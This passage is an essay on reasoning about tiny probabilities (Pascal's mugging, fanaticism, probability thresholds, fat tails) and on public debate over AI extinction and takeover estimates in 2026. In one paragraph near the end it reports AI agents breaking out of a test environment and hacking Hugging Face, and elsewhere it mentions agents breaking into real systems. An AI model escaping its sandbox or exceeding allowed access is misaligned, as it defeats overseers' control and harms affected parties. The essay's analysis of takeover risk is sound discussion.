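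Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore either let distant events affect the choice or deny that a better chance of a better total is better. Wilkinson adds a case about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history scholars know poorly. Under some kinds of uncertainty about how good life was there, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the risky option now, even though she knows she would stop preferring it once she learned the truth, whatever it was.

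These arguments are good, but their principles also cause problems for fanatics. Kosonen points out that two of them conflict when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a game consists of flipping a coin until it lands heads, and saves 2^n lives if that takes n flips. Let S be the number saved. A worse version always saves one life fewer. If two copies of the better game use the same flips, they save 2S lives together. Two copies of the worse game can instead be linked so that exactly one of them ends on its first flip. That copy saves 1 life and the other saves 2S − 1, where S comes from a new run of flips, so the total is again 2S. Two copies of the worse game can therefore be exactly as good as two copies of the better one, which is impossible if each game's value is independent of what happens elsewhere. A fanatic can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes,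 but then needs a reason for the limit.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism also makes people obsessed with infinity. A fanatic has to value any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good, so a slightly better chance of eternal bliss would outweigh a certain cure for every disease. Fanaticism avoids some odd results about distant planets and ancient history, but this implication is a serious drawback.

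### Putting a ceiling on value

If payoffs have a maximum value, the mugger can't raise the value of his offer without limit. Suppose each extra century of life is worth half as much as the one before, so that x years are worth 1 − 2^(−x/100). Then no life is worth more than 1, and Pascal's spare day is worth at most about 0.00002. A 10^-16 chance of something worth at most 1 isn't worth a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

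The dying woman would accept the devil's first three exchanges, which give her a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. She would refuse the fourth, even if the devil offered eternal life, because 1,000 years already has 99.9% of the maximum value and the remaining value can't make up for another 0.1% risk.

It may be reasonable to think that the value of lengthening one person's life has a limit. It is much harder to accept a limit on the value of saving more people, because the billionth person has as much to lose as the first. A limit on the total value of good lives would also make it less important to help people today if enough people had already lived happily in another galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas find it even less plausible that badness has a limit, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

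### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, uses 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks people can reasonably differ about the figure. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is below all three thresholds.

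Monton argues that people only live once. Expected value is a good guide for someone who gambles often enough for the results to average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen at the mugger's odds. A person who took a 1 in 10 quadrillion gamble every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever winning. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so the results can average out across all of them. If everyone alive gambled every second for 80 years, they would win about 2,000 times. But this works only if the gambles are independent, and the mugger's are not. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so a billion people who paid him would probably all lose.

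The main difficulty with a threshold is that a probability depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe this century is far above Buffon's threshold. But the chance that the catastrophe begins in any particular hour is about 1 in 88 million, so someone who applied the rule hour by hour would ignore the whole risk. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Everyone should want to play, but each result is so improbable that someone following the rule would ignore them all.

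Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, because most of the payouts are in the middle. Catastrophes with a total probability of 1% also count, however finely someone divides them, if the cut-off is much lower than 1%. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, the same weakness that let the devil charge for every exchange.

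A threshold also removes the reason for making small risks smaller. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. An engineer who used Buffon's threshold would have no reason to prefer a reactor with a 1 in a billion chance of exploding to one with a 1 in 20,000 chance.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more modest case for rounding, based on the fact that people's evidence is often too coarse to tell a tiny probability from zero. This seems right about the mugger, since nobody has evidence that distinguishes 10^-16 from 10^-30. But it wouldn't justify rounding in a lottery, where the odds can be tiny and exactly known.

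### Adjusting the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that people should correct wild estimates before acting on them. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate out of many will usually pick one whose estimate is too high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same point about speculative projects, because more uncertain estimates leave more room for mistakes that inflate them.

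Karnofsky's correction combines the estimate with a prior, meaning what someone would have expected before seeing it. Suppose that both the prior and the estimate's errors follow a bell curve. If the prior has mean m and spread s (its standard deviation), and the estimate is e with an error of spread t, the adjusted value is

(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Let the prior have mean 0 and spread 1, so that most projects do roughly no good or a little good or harm. Someone then estimates that a project is worth 1,000, with an error of spread 1,000. The adjusted value is

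(0 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.001.

| Estimate | Spread of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

So a careful estimate of 2 counts a thousand times as much as a rough estimate of 1,000. If the uncertainty grows in proportion to the claim, the mugger makes his offer worth less by promising more.

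The adjustment does this without changing the rule for making decisions, but its result depends heavily on the prior. On a bell curve with spread 1, the chance that any project is worth 1,000 is less than 1 in 10^200,000. Nobody could justify that much confidence about charity or science, where a few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than most. A prior that allows for such successes shrinks large estimates less, and may make the mugger's offer worth accepting again. The adjustment also fails if the error assigned to an estimate doesn't grow enough with the size of the estimate. If someone estimated a trillion with an error of spread 1,000, the adjusted value would be a million. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, and examines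 how far this would protect him from future muggers.

Karnofsky didn't think the adjustment disposed of AI risk, and he later helped direct large grants to work on it.

### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate economics. According to his 2009 "dismal theorem," the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite under some conditions, so people should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce its probability.

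The result needs a fat-tailed risk, meaning one where extreme outcomes are improbable but their probability falls slowly as they get worse. It also needs a measure of wellbeing with no floor. Suppose that wellbeing is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. (This is the case γ = 2 in Jones's model of AI and growth.) Halving consumption lowers wellbeing from −1 to −2, a loss of 1. Falling to a quarter is a loss of 3, and to an eighth a loss of 7. Now suppose that the chance of falling to a half is 1 in 1,000, to a quarter 1 in 2,000, to an eighth 1 in 4,000, and so on. The expected loss is

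0.001 × 1 + 0.0005 × 3 + 0.00025 × 7 + ...

The terms approach 0.002 rather than zero, so the sum is infinite even though the chance that anything bad happens is only 1 in 500. If each further halving were a quarter as likely as the last, instead of half as likely, the sum would be less than 0.003.

Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid when people have little data. They have to estimate both the average climate response and how much it varies, and their uncertainty about the variability fattens the tail. No amount of ordinary evidence rules out the most extreme cases, because such cases hardly ever occur.

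The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In the example above, the sum would be finite if γ were 1.5, because each halving of consumption would then multiply the loss by only about 1.4. Nordhaus also objected to a measure of wellbeing that goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Someone with such preferences would pay any amount to avoid the slightest chance of losing everything, but people cross roads and take dangerous jobs for extra pay. He added that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence got worse.

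Nordhaus is right that the infinity arises because Weitzman's measure puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be, just as Pascal's puts no limit on how good one can be. Governments already assume a limit when they put finite prices on small risks of death. But Weitzman's practical point still holds with a limit. If the tail is fat, the expected loss depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome is assumed to be and how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse, and there is little data on either. A cost-benefit study that reports only the most likely damage can therefore miss most of the expected loss.

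### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

A 1% chance of catastrophe is a hundred trillion times the probability that Pascal assigns to the mugger's claim in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50% when asked for the chance of human extinction in the next decade. None of them said that the chance was one in a sextillion but worth attention because the future is so large. The piece also gives its author's guess of about 1%, roughly the proportion of Americans who are in prison.

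These numbers could be far too high and still justify precautions. Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that societies routinely act on risks of one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and on any one flight the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million. Airlines still train pilots to fly on the remaining engine, and before each take-off pilots plan what to do if one fails. Astronomers look for large asteroids, although Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing one hitting the Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

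American and European regulators advise that a failure that would destroy a large airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives a rate of one in 10 million. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided by 100 to get the limit for each one.

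The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks are one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industry may normally impose on members of the public, and it considers a yearly risk of 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

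A 1% chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. This equals the American benchmark for damage to a nuclear reactor's core, although such damage may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. It also equals the highest risk that the British limit allows for people near a factory, but the risk of extinction would fall on everyone alive.

The comparison is limited because aviation regulators can use test results and data from millions of flights, while estimates of AI risk depend largely on judgement. This is a good reason to be less confident in the AI estimates, but not to treat the risk as tiny. Some of the precautions Lewis describes may also be excessive, which, as he says, would mean that they cost more than they are worth. Someone would have to show that with an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

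*Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a better objection to this kind of argument. People wear seatbelts on journeys where the chance of dying is about one in a million, but their lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and they may be following a policy against that larger risk. So seatbelts don't show that people should make any sacrifice for a one in a million chance of an enormous payoff. Lewis partly accepts this, and suggests asking whether a risk reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. AI risk passes that test easily, because the estimates are already of the total risk.

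### The chance that one person makes a difference

A large risk doesn't mean any one person can do much about it. In a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, someone who works in AI safety suggests that this is the best version of the Pascal's mugging objection. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the chance that one researcher's career prevents it may be tiny.

Voting has the same structure. Lewis cites an estimate that a single vote has between a 1/n and 10/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, depending on how close the election is. If 10 million people vote in a country of 15 million, and the better party would be worth $1,000 to each person in the country, then a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result is worth a hundredth of a cent to the voter but $1,500 to the country. As the electorate grows, the chance falls but the number of people who benefit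 rises, so a vote can be worthwhile without an astronomical payoff.

Similarly, suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety for their whole careers and together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million, which in expectation saves about 8,300 of the people now alive. If instead $10 billion of spending achieves the same reduction, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by one in a billion and saves about eight people in expectation. One in a billion is below Lewis's one in a million, but the donation, like the vote, contributes a share of a much larger effect.

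A rule that told each person to ignore tiny chances of making a difference would fail badly when many people had to act together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems that could each fire at it at a small cost. If there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, they have over a 99% chance of stopping the asteroid if they all fire. But each operator's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so if they all followed his rule, nobody would fire. If they instead apply the rule to their combined chance, they should all fire, and the same reasoning then allows work on AI risk.

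The voting comparison depends on evidence that the joint effort works. We know how votes decide elections, but no one has measured how much 10,000 safety researchers would lower the risk from AI, and some of their work might raise it by making AI more capable. If the whole field had only a one in a quadrillion chance of helping, dividing the credit among its members wouldn't strengthen the case. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream long-term projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer reactors. But he also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

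## Discussing unlikely catastrophes in public

Most people hear about a possible catastrophe in a headline or a short quotation, without the definitions, dates and reasoning behind it. Some of the resulting mistakes make the risk look smaller than it is, and others make it look bigger.

### Four common mistakes

People often treat a speculative risk as no risk at all. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A risk is speculative when there is little data about it, which is no reason to put its probability near zero. Price's rule helps decide whether a risk is worth examining, but not whether a ban would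 do more good than harm.

The opposite mistake is to treat something as likely because nobody can rule it out. Walter Wagner, who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, told the comedy programme *The Daily Show* in 2009 that the chance of disaster was one in two, because it would either happen or not. But two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, and it is far more likely to lose.

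People also quote numbers without saying what they measure. On TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that the median AI researcher in a survey saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question that best fits this figure also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* calls several estimates "different numbers on the same claim", although the claims differ. Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% chance that all humans die within a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky was nearly certain of extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

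The fourth mistake is to judge a claim by the speaker's motives. *Nature*'s editors suggested that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies attract investment. On the other side, New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* says it was easy to dismiss the investor Peter Thiel's warning against overregulation because he had put money into AI companies, but takes the warning seriously. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, such as a company's unpublished test results, but not when anyone can check the argument.

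### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of a nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt about "extremely powerful bombs". A team in Chicago produced a chain reaction in 1942.

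Rutherford had a good reason for his view. Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. He was right that this method would never supply power, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would. James Chadwick had already discovered the neutron, which makes chain reactions possible, in Rutherford's laboratory the year before.

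People tell the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power because he was wrong. They seldom mention that most physicists quickly and correctly dismissed cold fusion in 1989, or that the physicist Homi Bhabha wrongly predicted in 1955 that controlled fusion power would arrive within twenty years. Measuring how reliable experts' dismissals are would require collecting the correct ones as well as the famous mistakes.

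Sceptics also choose stories that support their view. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes its writer hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, and doubts the new warnings partly because the earlier disasters never came. But even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 45%.

### How fear affects judgements of probability

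In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The probability affected people's answers much less when they dreaded the outcome than when they stood to lose only money.

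People tend to overlook how unlikely a danger is when it provokes strong emotions, which Sunstein called "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median answer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described a gruesome death, the median was $100 for both. Sunstein concluded that vivid dangers can create a demand for regulation that their probability doesn't justify, and that changing the subject may calm people better than statistics do.

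Most people also don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless something prompts them to think about the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, as Parfit had predicted for a similar example. When the researchers added that humanity would have a very good future if it avoided extinction, about three-quarters thought so.

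All these answers were hypothetical, and none of the experiments was about AI. But the results suggest that a frightening description of extinction could make a 1% risk and a 10% risk feel about the same.

### The accelerator scares

In 1999 *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" about the collider at Brookhaven. The laboratory's director then asked physicists for the safety review. In September 2008 *The Sun* announced "End of the world due in nine days", referring to the day the Large Hadron Collider would start. CERN only sent beams around the ring that day, and the first collisions came more than a year later. Some physicists answered the fears with contempt, including Brian Cox, who used an obscenity to describe anyone who believed that the collider would destroy the world.

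The courts never decided whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii in 2008, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm didn't give Wagner the right to sue. Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint that year. It held that a general mistrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that even someone who fears the end of the world has to explain how it could happen.

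The German court's requirement is a sensible way to screen out fears with no plausible mechanism, but it doesn't help a judge once someone has described one. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) points out that every possible expert witness has a personal stake, whether it is a career in physics or a fear of being killed by a black hole from the collider. Johnson suggests that judges look for signs of defective theory, faulty work, credulity and bias. This is good advice for anyone who can't follow the science, because you don't need to be a physicist to notice that all the reviewers work for the laboratory they are reviewing.

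### Is an intelligence explosion a scientific topic?

In October 2013 the mathematician David Sumpter called the intelligence explosion and many other futurist arguments "nonsense" in a guest post on the blog of Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg. Sumpter wrote that scientists make models, test their predictions against data and revise the models. He thought that people discussing an intelligence explosion did none of this.

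In *No nonsense*, Häggström (2013) accepted this description of science but not the conclusion. Nobody can yet test a forecast of the climate in 2100 either, but climate scientists derive such forecasts from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect. He thought people could study an intelligence explosion the same way, starting from evidence about computer hardware and human reasoning, though he admitted that climate science was incomparably more developed.

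Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion must be very unlikely because it is so much harder than building a robot that can stay upright while walking for two minutes in a light gust of wind. He replied that a much harder task isn't necessarily much less likely to succeed. He had finished all 16 half marathons he had started in his city, so he gave himself a 97% chance of finishing the next one and a 99.5% chance of completing its first 500 metres. A commenter added that the same argument would have ruled out a Moon landing in 1919, when rockets could hardly fly straight.

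Sumpter answered that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely and didn't know whether one would happen. He objected that he could think of many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, and had no data to choose between them. He had used the word "nonsense" as someone handing out research money might, to describe a field with so little evidence.

Häggström was right that the two claims he attributed to Sumpter undermine each other. If the topic is unscientific, so is the statement that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. Sumpter's complaint about data was fair in 2013 but is much less so now, because METR and others measure how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up research.

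### The debate of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

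Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon denied that his warnings were a marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His posts are therefore good evidence of what people at these companies believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

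Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do what people intend. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but said nobody knows how to estimate the chance. In an Arab News column, Mekelberg reported Hubinger's "more than 10%" as "10 percent".

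The political effect of Coxon's posts is easy to overstate. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the posts alerted lawmakers to the threat. But Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on the day Coxon resigned, and CBS News quotes a statement made five days earlier by Senator Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of a planned American ban.

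Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure in TIME in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says he isn't claiming precision and that the figure reflects basic disagreements that nobody will settle until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Wagner also said 50%, but Irving at least bases his figure on specific open questions. Someone who weighed those questions differently could arrive at 10% or 80%.

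Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures in Toronto in November. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which summarizes Christiano (2026), reports that he thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but expects the risk to remain very high even with realistic policies. On a podcast that month, where he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen, he put the risk of a takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

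| Speaker | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None given | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None given | About 10% |
| Irving | AI kills all humans | None given | None given | About 50% |
| Christiano, lectures | AI takeover | None given | People build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, podcast | AI takeover | Next year | Higher if developers race without precautions | About 10% |

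The last figure is among the lowest in the table, but it covers only one year. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the chance of a takeover within a decade would be 65%. A takeover also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so it would be wrong to average these numbers or report that experts put the risk at 10% to 50%.

### The sceptics' replies

LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies the phrase "zero concerns" to that view, but in the article it describes his attitude to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. LeCun blames badly designed test environments for these incidents and says they are "totally preventable". He also said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". The same objection could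 be made to LeCun, who has his own AI company.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Coxon's account of opinion inside the companies seriously. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that people who understand AI don't necessarily understand war or politics, and that none of them has properly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. This is a good objection to high estimates of extinction risk, though less so to estimates of takeover risk. In his full headline, Marcus denies that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, but Coxon had written only that people at the companies believe it could.

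The science writer Philip Ball thinks the numbers are irrelevant. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. But tracing a belief to the industry doesn't show that it is false, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

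### Which premises divide the speakers

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one to find the underlying disagreements.

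| Type of premise | Share of underlying disagreements | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one before the damage became permanent. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

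One podcaster chose the guests, and they may not have shared all their reasons. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted, but that checks only the first stage of the analysis. Still, the result agrees with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long project, which brought concerned and sceptical people together.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. LeCun and Christiano agree that the agents broke out of the test environment. LeCun thinks the environment was leaky and the agents did what people had asked them to do. Christiano thinks the hack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim for full control.

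Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that evidence can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts. Irving expects the decisive evidence to come too late. Both could be right, because experiments can show whether today's models deceive their testers, but only building a superintelligence would conclusively test whether people can control it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

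Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

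The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI's ability to cause such harms 0.18 points higher after reading about extinction. The best evidence that the items distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people rated the seriousness of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment didn't replicate it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

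Reading a few articles about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show what happens to research budgets or to a parliament's limited time. Marcus separately charges that a decade of talk about doom has helped the leading AI companies raise billions. The experiments don't address that claim either.

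Polls also find that concern about AI is widespread. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. All three polls predate Coxon's resignation, and they don't measure how probable people think a catastrophe is, since someone can be very concerned about a 1% risk.

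### A checklist

Anyone who states or reads a claim about an unlikely catastrophe can check a few things:

- Name the outcome. Extinction, a takeover and the death of a tenth of humanity are different events.
- Give the time span and any conditions, such as "if nobody slows down".
- Say whose estimate it is and when they made it. For a survey, give the question and say who answered.
- Say whether the number comes from data, a model or personal judgement.
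- Don't turn "could" into "will", or "speculative" into "impossible".
- Check the argument before the speaker's motives, unless the claim rests on the speaker's word.
- Ask what evidence would raise or lower the estimate, and whether it could arrive in time.
- Judge any proposed response separately, by what it would cost and how far it would reduce the risk.
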